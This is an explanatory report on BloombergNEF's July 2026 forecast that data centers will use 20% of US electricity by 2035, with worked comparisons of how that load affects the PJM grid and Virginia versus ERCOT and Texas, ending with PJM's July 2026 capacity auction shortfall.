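# BloombergNEF's July 2026 data center forecast and its effects on the grid in Virginia and Texas

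## The July 2026 forecast and the two power systems behind it

A data center is a building that houses computers and the equipment that powers and cools them. Data centers are now one of the main reasons U.S. electricity use rises each year. According to the federal Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026), consumption stayed nearly flat for 15 years, then grew by an average of 2.1% a year over the last five. The agency expects growth to continue through 2050, with data center servers as a major factor.

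On July 21, 2026, BloombergNEF (BNEF), Bloomberg's energy research firm, published a forecast of US data center growth. Data centers use 5.9% of US electricity now, and BNEF expects their share to reach about 12% in 2030 and 20% in 2035. The full report is available only to clients, so these percentages come from press coverage, including Tom's Hardware's *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035* (2026) and TechSpot's *Data centers on track to consume 20% of US power by 2035* (2026). BNEF's free online summary, *Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026), forecasts 118 gigawatts (GW) of installed data center capacity in 2030 and 194 GW in 2035. The country had a little over 47 GW at the end of 2025, according to the trade publication Utility Dive (2026).

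The press accounts also report that data centers would use 34% of the electricity in PJM and 22% in ERCOT in 2035. PJM Interconnection operates the grid and the wholesale power market in all or parts of 13 states, including Virginia, and the District of Columbia. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) does the same for most of Texas. Tom's Hardware took both figures from TechCrunch, and ITdaily's *AI data centers could consume a fifth of all US power* gives the same numbers. TechSpot describes the PJM figure as a share of capacity and as PJM's own expectation, which looks like a mistake.

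Both percentages describe grids rather than states, which matters more for Virginia than for Texas. ERCOT covers most of Texas, so its 22% is a fair approximation for the state. PJM's 34% combines Virginia with Ohio, New Jersey, the Chicago area and other places, and Virginia's own share could be much higher. *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026), from the power industry's research institute, EPRI, uses the state-level data needed to estimate that share. The Texas figure is only two percentage points above the national 20%.

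### Power and energy

BNEF's gigawatt figures, such as the 194 GW, are capacity, roughly the most power that the data centers can draw, while its percentages, such as the 20%, are shares of energy. A gigawatt is a unit of power, the rate at which a customer draws electricity at one moment. A terawatt-hour (TWh) is a unit of energy, the amount that a customer uses over a period of time. A site that draws 1 GW for a thousand hours uses 1 TWh.

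A year has 8,760 hours, so if all the data centers in the 2035 forecast ran at full power all year, the sum would be:

194 GW × 8,760 hours = 1,699,440 GWh, or about 1,700 TWh

Americans used a record 4,195 TWh of electricity in 2025. Data centers running at full capacity would need about 40% of that amount, rather than 20%. Part of the difference is that the country will use more electricity by 2035. The rest is that data centers do not run at full capacity, because operators build for the busiest hour plus a margin, and servers are often idle. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study, assumes that AI servers work at 80% of their computing capability while they train a model. For inference, which means running a finished model for its users, it assumes only 20% in 2030. An idle AI server still draws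 about a fifth of its rated power.

For 194 GW of data centers to use 20% of US electricity, they would have to run below full power on average, and how far below depends on the national total in 2035. Estimates of that total differ. EIA projects growth of 0.9% to 1.6% a year, which would raise the total from 4,195 TWh to between 4,590 and 4,920 TWh after ten years. Smith and colleagues use a much higher total from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees grid reliability. They estimate that data centers will use 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8% of US electricity, which implies a national total of about 5,500 TWh already in that year.

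| Assumed US total in 2035 | 20% of the total | Average draw | Average as a share of 194 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,590 TWh (slower growth in EIA's range) | 918 TWh | 105 GW | 54% |
| 4,920 TWh (faster growth in EIA's range) | 984 TWh | 112 GW | 58% |
| 5,500 TWh (2030 total implied by Smith and colleagues, no growth afterwards) | 1,100 TWh | 126 GW | 65% |

The last column gives the implied average utilization. Judging by BNEF's older figures, the firm is probably assuming utilization closer to the top of the range. Kou and Limandibhratha's *Power for AI*, the public summary of BNEF's April 2025 forecast, projected that 78 GW of data centers would draw 49 GW on average in 2035, or 63%. The current share gives a similar result. If data centers use 5.9% of roughly 4,195 TWh a year, they draw about 28 GW on average, or 60% of the 47 GW in place at the end of 2025. AI should raise utilization,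 according to the Bloomberg text in Energy Connects' *What AI Bubble?* (2025).

If 63% still holds, 194 GW of data centers would use about 1,070 TWh. That would be 20% of the total only if the country used about 5,340 TWh in 2035. Consumption would have to grow by 2.4% a year for ten years, a bit faster than in the last five years and well above EIA's range. This is a reconstruction, not a figure BNEF has published, but it suggests that the 20% share assumes fast growth across the whole power system. If other demand grew more slowly, the same data centers would take a larger share.

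Smith and colleagues define power capacity as what a data center can supply to its servers and other computing equipment, excluding power for cooling. If BNEF counts its 194 GW the same way, the data centers could draw more than 194 GW in total, and the real utilization would be lower than in the table.

The Berkeley estimate for 2030 is 11.8%, almost the same as BNEF's 12%, though the researchers used a different method. They counted the servers and chips that manufacturers expect to ship and modeled how much electricity each device uses. (Spread over BNEF's 118 GW, their 649 TWh again gives a utilization of 63%.) The match offers only limited support for BNEF's figure, because the Berkeley model leaves out limits on grid power, which BNEF's base forecast depends on, and the Berkeley range is wide, from 9.5% to 15.3%. EPRI's range for the same year is 9% to 17%, so 12% is typical of recent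 forecasts for 2030. Few forecasters have gone as far out as 2035, so there are fewer estimates to compare with BNEF's 20%.

### How BNEF builds the forecast

BNEF's analysts track data center projects across the US, from early-stage proposals to sites under construction, and estimate when each could open. Their base forecast is the development they consider likely after accounting for the difficulty of getting land, permits and, above all, power.

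The forecast depends heavily on how long projects take to develop. In *Power for AI*, Kou and Limandibhratha put the typical development time at about seven years, including 4.8 years before construction begins. For the July 2026 forecast, BNEF split developers into two groups and found that hyperscalers (Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon Web Services) now need 5.3 years, while other developers need 8.4. Nearly all of the difference is in the pre-construction stage, which takes hyperscalers 3 years and other developers 5.7. BNEF also finds that development times are getting shorter, which brings capacity forward into the forecast period.

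BloombergNEF expects the slower group, developers other than the hyperscalers, to have 138 GW of capacity by 2035, compared with 57 GW for the hyperscalers (the parts add up to 195 because of rounding). If a company outside the big four started a project in July 2026 and took 8.4 years to complete it, the data center would open around the end of 2034. Most of the 138 GW therefore has to come from projects that developers have already begun or at least announced.

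In April 2025, BNEF forecast about 78 GW for 2035. It raised that forecast by 36% to 106 GW in December 2025, then by another 83% to 194 GW in July 2026, about two and a half times the April 2025 figure. The July forecast for 2030 is 118 GW, 52% above the December one, which implies that in December BNEF expected about 78 GW in 2030, the same amount it had forecast for 2035 in April. The July forecast for 2030 is also higher than the December forecast for 2035.

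Both the number of projects and their size grew. BloombergNEF's *AI and the Power Grid*, the summary of the December forecast, reports nearly 150 new projects in a year, almost a quarter of them above 500 megawatts (half a gigawatt), more than double the previous year's share. The announced pipeline grew by a further 101 GW between December and July. Nathalie Limandibhratha of BNEF told Utility Dive that a 1 GW project had counted as large a year earlier. The pipeline now has more than 70 projects of at least that size, a few of them up to 10 GW, which is about New York City's peak demand.

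The pipeline grew by 101 GW, and the forecast for 2035 grew by 88 GW. The two numbers cover different sets of projects, but they are close enough to show how strongly the forecast follows announcements, which cost developers little.

BNEF's errors so far have been on the low side. The 47 GW installed at the end of 2025 was 16% more than it had forecast. The largest miss was in Texas, where BNEF had estimated 7.4 GW in ERCOT and the actual figure was about 8.9 GW. PJM had the most capacity, about 16 GW, and the two grids together hold over half of the national total. In December, according to Axios (2025), BNEF still expected Texas to reach only 14 GW by 2035. This record counts somewhat in BNEF's favor, but data centers that opened in 2025 were already under construction when it made its forecast for that year, and most of the capacity in the 2035 figure is far from that stage.

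The firm ran a second calculation, based on chip sales rather than construction projects. It used an AI chip sales outlook from Bloomberg Intelligence, another Bloomberg research arm, to estimate how much power the chips would need if nothing else limited their deployment. The result is 325 GW of data center capacity added worldwide between 2023 and 2033, including 207 GW in the US. The base forecast for the US in 2033 is 144 GW, which is 63 GW lower. BloombergNEF attributes the difference to energy constraints and treats the chip scenario as an upper bound. The gap for AI computing is wider than 63 GW, because the chip scenario covers only AI servers, while the 144 GW also includes other kinds of computing.

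BNEF lists several ways the two outlooks could be reconciled but does not choose among them. Companies might buy fewer chips than Bloomberg Intelligence expects, put more of them abroad, or discard old chips sooner to make room for new ones. They might also build data centers and power plants faster than anyone has before. The forecast implies that BNEF thinks power, rather than demand for computing, will limit how much the US builds.

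### How much of the pipeline is real

Observers disagree on whether BNEF's forecasts are aggressive or conservative. Utility Dive (2025) called the December figure of 106 GW one of the more aggressive estimates to date. E&E News' *Data center boom may need 36% more power than previously thought* noted that the firm tends to be more conservative than the federal government and other analysts. BNEF's analysts place the July forecast in the middle of the estimates for 2030, which span about 100 GW. S&P, for example, expects demand to exceed 180 GW by then.

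BNEF's own data provide the most concrete reason for doubt. Of the 100 largest announced projects in the US, 52 come from companies that have never built a data center, and those 52 add up to 87 GW. Experienced developers are also proposing projects much larger than any they have delivered. Among the 100 largest projects, the median project was 2.1 times the size of its developer's largest previous one in early 2015 and 8.7 times by the end of 2025. BNEF says, perhaps too mildly, that this may not lead to cancellations but raises the risk in carrying the projects out.

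Double counting is another problem. Patricia Taylor of the American Public Power Association, which represents city-owned and other public utilities, told Utility Dive that developers commonly "shop around" the same project in neighboring jurisdictions, so two or three utilities may each expect it. Ohio, much of which is in PJM, offers some evidence of how much this inflates the numbers. When Ohio Power introduced a tariff that made large customers commit money up front, its pipeline of requests fell from more than 30 GW to 13 GW, according to BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026). BNEF, like most forecasters, does not simply add up such requests, but the pipeline it works from has grown under the same conditions. ERCOT's list of connection requests is also swollen.

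Some older objections have less force against this forecast. In late 2025 the consulting firm Grid Strategies argued that utilities were wrong to expect 90 GW of additional data center load by 2030, and that market evidence supported about 65 GW. BNEF's base forecast adds about 71 GW between the end of 2025 and 2030, which is close to Grid Strategies' figure. London Economics International, in a report for the Southern Environmental Law Center, calculated that meeting the US projections for 2030 would take 90% of the world's chip supply. BNEF's chip scenario gives the US 64% of AI chips by power demand in 2033, and the base forecast requires less than that scenario. The 64% share is open to doubt, but it is not absurd on its face.

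Supply shortages and politics could still slow data center growth. Tom's Hardware reports that close to half of the data centers planned for 2026 face delay or cancellation, and that developers may wait up to five years for high-power transformers. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott ordered state officials on August 3, 2026 to audit data center projects for public subsidies, water use and effects on communities before the projects connect to the ERCOT grid. An analyst quoted by S&P Global thought such steps might temper S&P Global's demand forecast. BNEF published its own forecast two weeks before the order.

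### On-site gas and two accounts of the supply gap

If the grid cannot connect data centers fast enough, developers can build their own power plants next door. A developer with a finished building full of chips loses a great deal of money for every month without power. These plants mostly burn natural gas, because a gas plant needs less land than solar or wind and runs on demand. Developers have announced 124 GW of on-site gas for US data centers. BloombergNEF could match only 56% of it to a target start date, and it classes about 50 GW as speculative, with no timeline.

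How much of this gas does the forecast need? Two sets of numbers are in circulation, and they do not fit together.

In its public summary, BNEF estimates that the US grid has never taken on more than 10 GW of new data center demand in a single year. If that pace does not increase, BNEF says, developers will have to build 48 GW of on-site gas by 2035 to meet the base forecast. Going from 47 GW at the end of 2025 to 194 GW in 2035 requires an additional 147 GW. Ten years at 10 GW would supply 100 GW of that, leaving 47 GW, which is close to BNEF's figure.

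Tom's Hardware reports a record 7.1 GW of data center capacity in a single year. Holding that pace until 2035 would leave a shortfall of 19 GW, even with on-site gas. Ten years at 7.1 GW would supply 71 GW, leaving 76 GW unmet before on-site gas is counted. To reach a 19 GW shortfall, the analysts would have had to count on roughly 57 GW of on-site gas, though that figure is an inference.

Developers would need to build the 48 GW of gas power, and 19 GW would still be missing after that. It would be a mistake to add the two figures or to compare the 10 GW record with the 19 GW shortfall. The two records may also count different things, since one refers to demand and the other to capacity.

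The forecast depends on many gas plants that have not been built yet. In the November report, which Bloomberg Philanthropies commissioned, BloombergNEF estimates that all the announced on-site plants would emit 345 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, or 10% of the US power sector's 2025 emissions. Many developers describe their plants as a stopgap until a grid connection arrives, but BNEF suspects that keeping them on will make economic sense once they are running. Judging by the dates, though, much of the 124 GW may never run, which would leave some of the 194 GW of data centers without a power supply.

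### How PJM and ERCOT differ

The same new data center has different effects in Virginia and in Texas, because the two systems pay for power plants in different ways.

Most Virginians buy electricity from a regulated utility that has a monopoly in its territory. Dominion Energy, the largest of these utilities, owns power plants and power lines, and a state commission sets its rates. Dominion is also part of PJM, so it sells its plants' output into PJM's market and buys the electricity its customers need there.

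PJM pays for two products. One is energy, the electricity that plants deliver hour by hour. The other is capacity, a promise to be available when demand peaks in a future year. PJM forecasts that year's peak load, adds a safety margin, and holds an auction in which plants and other resources offer capacity. The winners get paid even if PJM needs them for only a few hours. Utilities and other suppliers share the cost, roughly according to how much their customers draw at peak times. Because PJM buys ahead, a data center can raise the price of capacity before it opens, even if it exists only in a forecast. Supply is already so tight that PJM's July 2026 auction bought less capacity than PJM wanted. In December 2025 BloombergNEF expected 31 GW of data centers in PJM by 2030, while EIA expected 28.7 GW of new power plants there over the same period.

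ERCOT holds no capacity auction to secure power plants' availability years ahead. Texas generators earn most of their money by selling energy, plus some payments for keeping reserves ready at short notice. Prices are modest in most hours but can rise to many times the usual level when supply is tight, and the prospect of those few high-priced hours is supposed to persuade investors to build plants. If data centers arrive faster than power plants, reserves shrink and prices rise. BloombergNEF's December summary put the danger after 2028. Axios adds that the firm predicted this even though it expected Texas to triple its solar power and expand battery storage from 10 GW to 40 GW by 2035.

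Bills also work differently. In most of ERCOT's territory, households choose among competing retailers, which buy power wholesale and set their own prices. Austin and San Antonio, which have kept their own utilities, and many rural cooperatives do not take part in this competition. Separate companies own the local lines and charge state-regulated rates, which customers pay whichever retailer they choose. When wholesale prices jump, Texans on fixed-price plans don't pay more until their contracts run out and the new offers are higher.

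In Virginia, Dominion passes its fuel and market power costs on to customers through charges that the state commission reviews and adjusts from time to time, so bills change later than market prices. When Dominion builds a plant, it recovers the cost from customers over decades, plus a regulated profit. Dominion's plants give customers some protection, because high PJM prices also raise what the plants earn. That protection weakens as demand outgrows the plants and Dominion has to buy more power than it sells.

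According to Tom's Hardware, PJM's independent market monitor, which watches the market for abuses, attributed a 75.5% rise in regional power costs to data center demand. ITdaily describes a 76% rise in prices over a year. These wholesale increases do not raise household bills by the same percentage, because part of each bill pays for poles and wires, and some of the energy comes from plants whose costs do not follow the market.

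In both states, regulated companies build new transmission lines and substations and recover the money from customers under cost allocation rules, which decide how much each group of customers pays. The World Resources Institute warns that homes and businesses could end up paying for unnecessary or underused infrastructure. If the data centers in BNEF's forecast are not built, a Texas investor who built a gas plant for them takes most of the loss on the plant, though other customers may still have to pay for the lines. In Virginia, customers could have to pay for the lines, for capacity that PJM bought based on the forecast, and for plants that the commission had already approved.

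## Data centers' share of electricity in Virginia and Texas

Data centers use about a quarter of the electricity in Virginia and about a twentieth in Texas, even though those in Virginia use only about one and a half times as much as those in Texas. BNEF gives percentages for whole grids, which don't show this contrast. The most useful state-level source is EPRI's three scenarios for 2030, published in February 2026.

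### How EPRI built its scenarios

EPRI's researchers began with the data centers in each state: those in operation, those under construction and those that developers have announced. They then assumed that some fraction of the unfinished projects would be running by 2030. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026) gives the fractions:

| Scenario | Under construction | In advanced planning | In early planning | Share of US electricity in 2030 |
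|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Most | 25% | None | 9% |
| Medium | All | 75% | 10% | 13% |
| High | All | All | 30% | 17% |

*Data centers' share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030* (Marshall, 2026) quotes Thomas Wilson, one of the study's authors, as saying it is very uncertain how many projects developers will complete. The article also cites the research firm Sightline Climate, which found that about a third of the data centers due to open in 2026 may open late or never open. A year's delay would have little effect on the 2030 totals, but cancellations would lower them considerably. Only the Low scenario allows for cancellations among projects already under construction.

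EPRI's forecasts, like BNEF's, have so far been too low. In 2024, the highest of EPRI's four scenarios had data centers using 9.1% of US electricity in 2030, which is about the same share as in its lowest scenario now. EPRI's forecast stops at 2030 because growth after that probably depends on projects that haven't been announced yet.

The scenarios also assume that data centers will run their equipment harder. *Powering Intelligence* (Blanford, Wilson and colleagues), a short brief on the study, puts the rated power of all the computing equipment at 35 to 44 GW in 2024 and 56 to 132 GW in 2030. *Climate Considerations in the Era of AI* (Scott, 2026) gives EPRI's figures for load as 21 to 22 GW in 2024 and 45 to 94 GW in 2030. Load was therefore between 48% and 63% of rated computing power in 2024, and would be 71% to 80% in 2030. Load includes cooling, so these percentages overstate how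 hard the computers themselves run. If data centers run their equipment no harder in 2030 than in 2024, they might use a quarter less electricity than EPRI projects.

EPRI counts small and large data centers, as well as cryptocurrency mines, where computers earn digital currency by doing calculations. It counts electricity from a neighboring power plant the same way as electricity from the grid.

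### Virginia

Virginia is the only state where data centers already use more than 20% of the electricity. EPRI puts the current share at a little over 25% and expects it to reach 39% to 57% by 2030, according to the brief by Blanford and colleagues. APPA, the public power association, repeats those figures. EPRI's FAQs and Marshall's article give a slightly higher range for 2030, 41% to 59%.

Even in the Low scenario, data centers would use a higher share of Virginia's electricity in 2030 than BNEF expects them to use across PJM as a whole in 2035. Blanford and colleagues attribute the increase to projects under construction or in advanced planning, which developers are less likely to abandon than early proposals.

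Latitude Media's *Mapping the data center power demand problem in three charts* reports, from EPRI's earlier study, that Virginia's data centers used nearly 34 TWh in 2023, or 25.59% of the state's electricity. The state's total was therefore about 133 TWh, and everything other than data centers used about 99 TWh. If that 99 TWh stays constant, data centers would reach a 39% share at about 63 TWh, nearly twice their 2023 use, and a 57% share at about 131 TWh, nearly four times.

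Much of this electricity would come from outside the state. In 2023, Virginia imported about 50 TWh, a third of its supply, from other parts of PJM, according to the Belfer Center's *Data Centers and Large-Scale Electric Growth*, a Harvard comparison of Virginia and Texas. That is more than its data centers used. Data centers can use a very high share of Virginia's electricity partly because power plants in other states help supply them, whereas ERCOT has few connections to other grids and must generate almost all of its own electricity.

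### Texas

EPRI's brief and FAQs give no percentage for Texas, but they imply that data centers would use at most 20% of the state's electricity in 2030 under the Medium scenario. In that scenario, only Arizona, Indiana, Iowa, Nebraska, Nevada, Oregon and Wyoming join Virginia above 20% by then.

Data centers in Texas used nearly 22 TWh in 2023, or 4.59% of the state's electricity, according to EPRI figures reported by Latitude Media. *Powering Data Centers* (Wilson, 2026) includes a chart ranking states by data centers' share of electricity, with Texas eleventh and somewhat above the national share of 4% to 5%. The ranking must be for 2024 rather than 2030, because it shows Indiana well below the national average, while EPRI expects Indiana to pass 20% by 2030.

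Energy Central's *Powering Intelligence*, a summary of the EPRI study, describes data center demand in Texas, including crypto mining, as comparable to Virginia's. If that is still true in 2030, Texas data centers would use the same 63 to 131 TWh. Other customers in Texas used about 457 TWh in 2023. If they use no more in 2030, the data centers' share would be 12% to 22%. The share would probably be lower, because other demand in Texas is growing too. EIA's *ERCOT increasingly meets rising demand with solar, wind, and batteries* reports that demand in ERCOT, which carries about 90% of the state's load, rose 5% in the first nine months of 2025 compared with a year earlier, though some of that increase came from data centers.

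This is a rough estimate, not an EPRI result, but it suggests that BNEF's 22% share for ERCOT in 2035 is plausible, if a bit high by EPRI's standards.

### The same load in a small and a large system

A data center's electricity counts twice in the calculation of the share: once in the data center total and once in the state total. If data centers use D terawatt-hours out of a state total of T, and developers add new data centers that use x, then:

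new share = (D + x) / (T + x)

This example assumes that x is 30 TWh a year in each state, which is what a constant 3.4 GW load would use, and that everything else stays as it was in 2023.

| | Virginia | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Data center use in 2023 | 34 TWh | 22 TWh |
| State total in 2023 | 133 TWh | 479 TWh |
| Data center use after adding 30 TWh | 64 TWh | 52 TWh |
| State total after adding 30 TWh | 163 TWh | 509 TWh |
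| Share before | 25.6% | 4.6% |
| Share after | 39% | 10% |

The same data centers raise the industry's share of electricity use by almost 14 percentage points in Virginia and less than 6 in Texas. That is enough for Virginia to reach EPRI's Low scenario. For Texas to reach 39%, developers would have to add data centers that use about 270 TWh, which is nine times as much as these use and twice what all of Virginia used in 2023.

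Supplying the 30 TWh would take roughly the same number of new power plants in Texas as in Virginia. But Texas has far more other demand, so more customers would share the cost of new lines, and an error in the data center forecast would be a smaller share of total demand.

### What utilities have sold

EPRI's state figures are estimates, because nobody meters all the data centers in a state and publishes the result, but utilities do report their electricity sales. According to EIA's *Commercial electricity sales have soared in Virginia, driven by data centers* (2026), sales to commercial customers in Virginia rose by nearly 30 million megawatt-hours (30 TWh) between 2019 and 2025. Only Texas had a larger increase, of just over 30 TWh, according to the reading of EIA's chart in Energy Central's *Commercial electricity sales have soared in Virginia, driven by data centers*. The worked example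 above is therefore close to what the two states have absorbed in six years, though not all of that electricity went to data centers. The 2025 numbers are preliminary.

Most of Virginia's increase is recent. In 2024 EIA reported that commercial sales had grown by 14 TWh in Virginia and 13 TWh in Texas between 2019 and 2023. National commercial sales grew by 14 TWh in those four years, so they fell in the other states combined. Unless EIA has revised the older numbers a lot, Virginia added another 16 TWh in the next two years.

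The usual 25% figure for Virginia may therefore be out of date. Adding 16 TWh to EPRI's 2023 numbers gives 50 TWh of data center use out of a total of 149 TWh, or about a third. That is closer to an upper limit than a best guess, since it attributes all growth in commercial sales to data centers and assumes that homes and factories used no more electricity than in 2023. Still, a state anywhere near 33% in 2025 could easily reach 39% by 2030.

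Commercial sales are an imperfect measure of data center use, mainly because utilities don't report data centers separately. VPAP's *Commercial vs. Residential Energy Use* (2025) explains that utilities divide customers into four groups (residential, commercial, industrial and transportation), so a server farm in Loudoun County is in the same category as a supermarket. EIA names electric vehicles and the electrification of buildings as other causes of Virginia's growth. Sales figures can also understate data center use. They leave out any electricity that a data center generates for itself, and if offices and shops become more efficient, their savings hide some of the growth in data centers.

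EIA has started to separate data center servers from other commercial computing in its annual outlook, according to OK Energy Today's *Data center electricity use on the rise* (2026). EIA estimates the servers' electricity use with a model rather than from meter readings, and assumes that servers draw about the same power at every hour of the day.

In the part of PJM that Dominion serves, which covers most of Virginia, the summer peak rose by 23% (about 4.5 GW) between 2019 and 2025, to 23.9 GW. The winter peak rose by 45% (about 7.9 GW) between the winters of 2019–20 and 2025–26, to 25.4 GW. If data centers' load is perfectly steady, as assumed above, its growth raised both peaks by the same amount. On that rough estimate, data centers could account for most of the summer increase, but about 3.4 GW of the winter increase must have another cause, such as colder weather or more electric heating.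 PJM expects the summer peak there to keep growing by 5.4% a year for ten years, to about 40 GW. A year earlier, it expected growth of 6.3% a year.

### Meter readings from Texas

For ERCOT, meter readings provide better evidence than sales. *Predicting the Unpredictable*, a 2026 study by Rosenberg, Goldberg and colleagues from ERCOT and the consulting firm DNV, uses readings from 54 data centers to estimate that ERCOT's data centers consumed 25.2 TWh in 2025, or 5.2% of the electricity on the grid. EPRI's figure of 4.6% for Texas in 2023 is consistent with this estimate.

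Most of the 54 sites drew far less than their grid connections allow. Among those with at least four and a half years of data, the average daily peak was about 20% of the approved connection for the first 1,000 days and rose to 30% by the end of the period. The highest peaks averaged only 40% to 50% after two years. A data center announced as 1 GW is therefore likely to have a steady demand of half a gigawatt or less, at least in its early years.

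Rosenberg and colleagues forecast that data centers will use 106.5 TWh in 2035 in their Base case, or 9.4% of ERCOT's electricity, and 11.3% in their High case. BNEF forecasts 22% for the same grid and year. Much of the difference comes from the total electricity use that Rosenberg and colleagues assume. Their Base case implies a total of about 1,130 TWh, more than twice what ERCOT carried in 2025. They appear to have taken that total from ERCOT's own April 2025 load forecast, which assumes much faster data center growth than they do. If all other demand stayed at its 2025 level, data centers' share would be 19% in the Base case and 22% in the High case, the same as BNEF's. Other demand in Texas will grow, so the Base share should be between 9% and 19%.

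Utilization is the larger uncertainty. In the Base case, 48 GW of data centers run at an average of about 25% of capacity in 2035, while BNEF's national figures suggest about 60%. At 60%, the same data centers would use about 250 TWh. The 54 sites included only six AI data centers and 13 crypto mines, and the sites with long records are older. They may be a poor guide to how heavily new AI data centers will run, but they are the sites ERCOT has actually measured.

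### 451 Research's estimates

451 Research, part of S&P Global, forecasts that data centers will require 16.6 GW of grid power in Virginia in 2026, up 27.7% from 2025, and 13.5 GW in Texas, up 35.9% (S&P Global, *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets*, 2026). If both states kept growing at those rates, data center demand in Texas would pass Virginia's by 2030. The Belfer Center also thinks Texas may become the largest market by then. Even so, data centers would use a much smaller share of the state's electricity in Texas than in Virginia.

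451 Research and BNEF count different things, so these numbers can't be compared directly with BNEF's 8.9 GW for ERCOT at the end of 2025. 451 Research includes crypto mines, hyperscale sites and leased sites, where an owner rents space to other companies. It leaves out most data centers that other businesses run for themselves, according to S&P Global's *Data center grid-power demand to rise 22% in 2025* (2025). It also counts only power from utilities, including power for cooling and lighting, whereas BNEF tracks installed capacity. For the whole country in 2025, 451 Research's figure is 64.4 GW and BNEF's is a little over 47 GW.

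Crypto mining distorts the comparison most in Texas. Leased and hyperscale sites make up Virginia's total, while mines and leased sites lead in Texas. S&P Global has described mining as the main source of data center demand there. Rosenberg and colleagues estimate that mines accounted for 51% of data center load in ERCOT in 2025, based on the sum of each site's highest draw. They expect that share to fall to 23% by 2035, partly because some owners are converting mines into cloud data centers. A mine can shut down for a few hours when power is expensive, which many cloud data centers can't easily do.

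451 Research's gigawatt figures seem to describe the power that utilities must be ready to supply, rather than what data centers draw at any one moment. Its growth rates imply about 9.9 GW in Texas in 2025. That is close to the 10.2 GW of installed capacity that Rosenberg and colleagues found in ERCOT, but they put the actual load on summer weekday afternoons at only 2.8 GW. For Virginia, the implied 2025 figure is 13 GW, more than half of the summer peak in Dominion's zone. That is hard to reconcile with data centers using a quarter or even a third of the state's electricity.

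Estimates of energy use also differ. S&P Global's *2026 US Data Centers and Energy Report* estimates that data centers nationwide used 366 TWh in 2025, about twice EPRI's estimate of 177 to 192 TWh for 2024. One year of growth cannot explain the gap, and neither can crypto mining, which both estimates include. S&P Global probably assumes that data centers run much closer to full power than EPRI does.

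The table lists the main figures for the two states and their grids. Only rows with the same measure are directly comparable.

| Source | Area | Year | Measure | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latitude Media, from EPRI | Virginia | 2023 | Share of electricity use | 25.6% (34 TWh) |
| Latitude Media, from EPRI | Texas | 2023 | Share of electricity use | 4.6% (22 TWh) |
| Blanford and colleagues | Virginia | 2030 | Share of electricity use | 39% to 57% |
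| Rosenberg and colleagues | ERCOT | 2025 | Share of electricity use | 5.2% (25 TWh) |
| Rosenberg and colleagues | ERCOT | 2035 | Share of electricity use, Base case | 9.4% (107 TWh) |
| BNEF, from press accounts | PJM | 2035 | Share of electricity use | 34% |
| BNEF, from press accounts | ERCOT | 2035 | Share of electricity use | 22% |
| EIA | Virginia | 2019–2025 | Increase in all commercial sales | Nearly 30 TWh |
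| Energy Central, from EIA | Texas | 2019–2025 | Increase in all commercial sales | Just over 30 TWh |
| S&P Global | Virginia | 2026 | Utility power demand, including crypto mining | 16.6 GW |
| S&P Global | Texas | 2026 | Utility power demand, including crypto mining | 13.5 GW |

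## PJM's July 2026 capacity auction

On July 14, 2026, PJM announced the results of its capacity auction for June 2028 to May 2029. It paid the highest price its rules allow and still bought less capacity than it needs. Virginia's data centers are in the same auction as households in New Jersey and Chicago, and everyone pays the same price.

### From a load forecast to a price

PJM begins by forecasting peak load for the delivery year, the 12 months from June 1 that the auction covers. Utilities report to PJM the data centers and other very large customers they expect, and PJM adds their demand to its forecast as "large load adjustments". For 2028/2029, it forecast a peak of 165,954 megawatts (MW).

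It then adds a reserve. PJM wants enough capacity to expect no more than one shortage in ten years, and for 2028/2029 it calculated that this would take plants with a combined size 20% above the peak. Plants break down, though, and solar panels produce nothing on a winter evening. PJM therefore credits each plant only with what it is likely to deliver when the system is under most strain. This credited amount is called unforced capacity, and all the auction's quantities and prices refer to it. In 2028/2029 the average megawatt of plant counts as about 0.78 MW. The calculation, which PJM's *2029/2030 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters* (2026) explains, is:

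reliability requirement = forecast peak × (1 + reserve margin) × average credit per megawatt

For 2028/2029, the last two terms multiply to 0.9401:

165,954 MW × 0.9401 = 156,013 MW

The requirement is lower than the forecast peak only because PJM measures it in these discounted megawatts.

Some utilities stay out of the auction and show PJM that they have enough capacity of their own. PJM subtracts their share and draws a demand curve for the rest, which sets the price it will pay at each level of capacity. The price is high when capacity is short of the requirement and falls as capacity rises past it.

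Plant owners then submit offers, each with a quantity and a minimum price. Most existing plants must take part. Customers can also offer to use less power when PJM asks, which is called demand response. PJM accepts the cheapest offers first and works upward until supply meets the demand curve. Every accepted plant gets the same price, however low its own offer was.

The price can be sensitive to small changes in demand. Suppose a grid operator needs 100 MW and has three offers: 60 MW at $50 per MW-day, 30 MW at $150 and 20 MW at $300. It needs part of the third offer, so it pays $300 for all 100 MW, or $30,000 a day. If it needed only 85 MW, the second offer would set the price and the total would be $12,750 a day, so a 15% cut in demand would reduce the cost by more than half.

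PJM also sets a price cap and a price floor, which were $325 and $175 per MW-day for 2028/2029. When supply is too short to meet the demand curve below the cap, the price is set at the cap and PJM buys the capacity available at that price.

### The second shortfall in a row

In July PJM accepted 138,318 MW at the cap. The utilities outside the auction had another 10,864 MW, for a total of 149,182 MW. That was 6,831 MW below the requirement, according to PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). The reserve margin was 14.7% instead of 20%.

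A shortfall of this kind means PJM will have thinner reserves in 2028, making it more likely, though not certain, that a heat wave or a run of plant failures will force it to cut customers off.

PJM also fell short in the previous auction, for 2027/2028, by 6,517 MW. PJM (2026) describes these two shortfalls as the first in its history for the whole region. In the auction for 2026/2027, it reached an 18.9% margin against a target of 18.6%. Some press accounts mistakenly describe July's shortfall as the third in a row, perhaps because July's auction was the third in a row with a price cap.

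PJM's rules require a "backstop" auction if three auctions in a row produce results more than one percentage point below the target. The auction planned for December 2026 could be the third.

PJM bought only 525 MW from new plants and upgrades to existing ones, down from 774 MW a year earlier. New plants accounted for 317 MW of the 525 MW, roughly the capacity of one modest gas plant.

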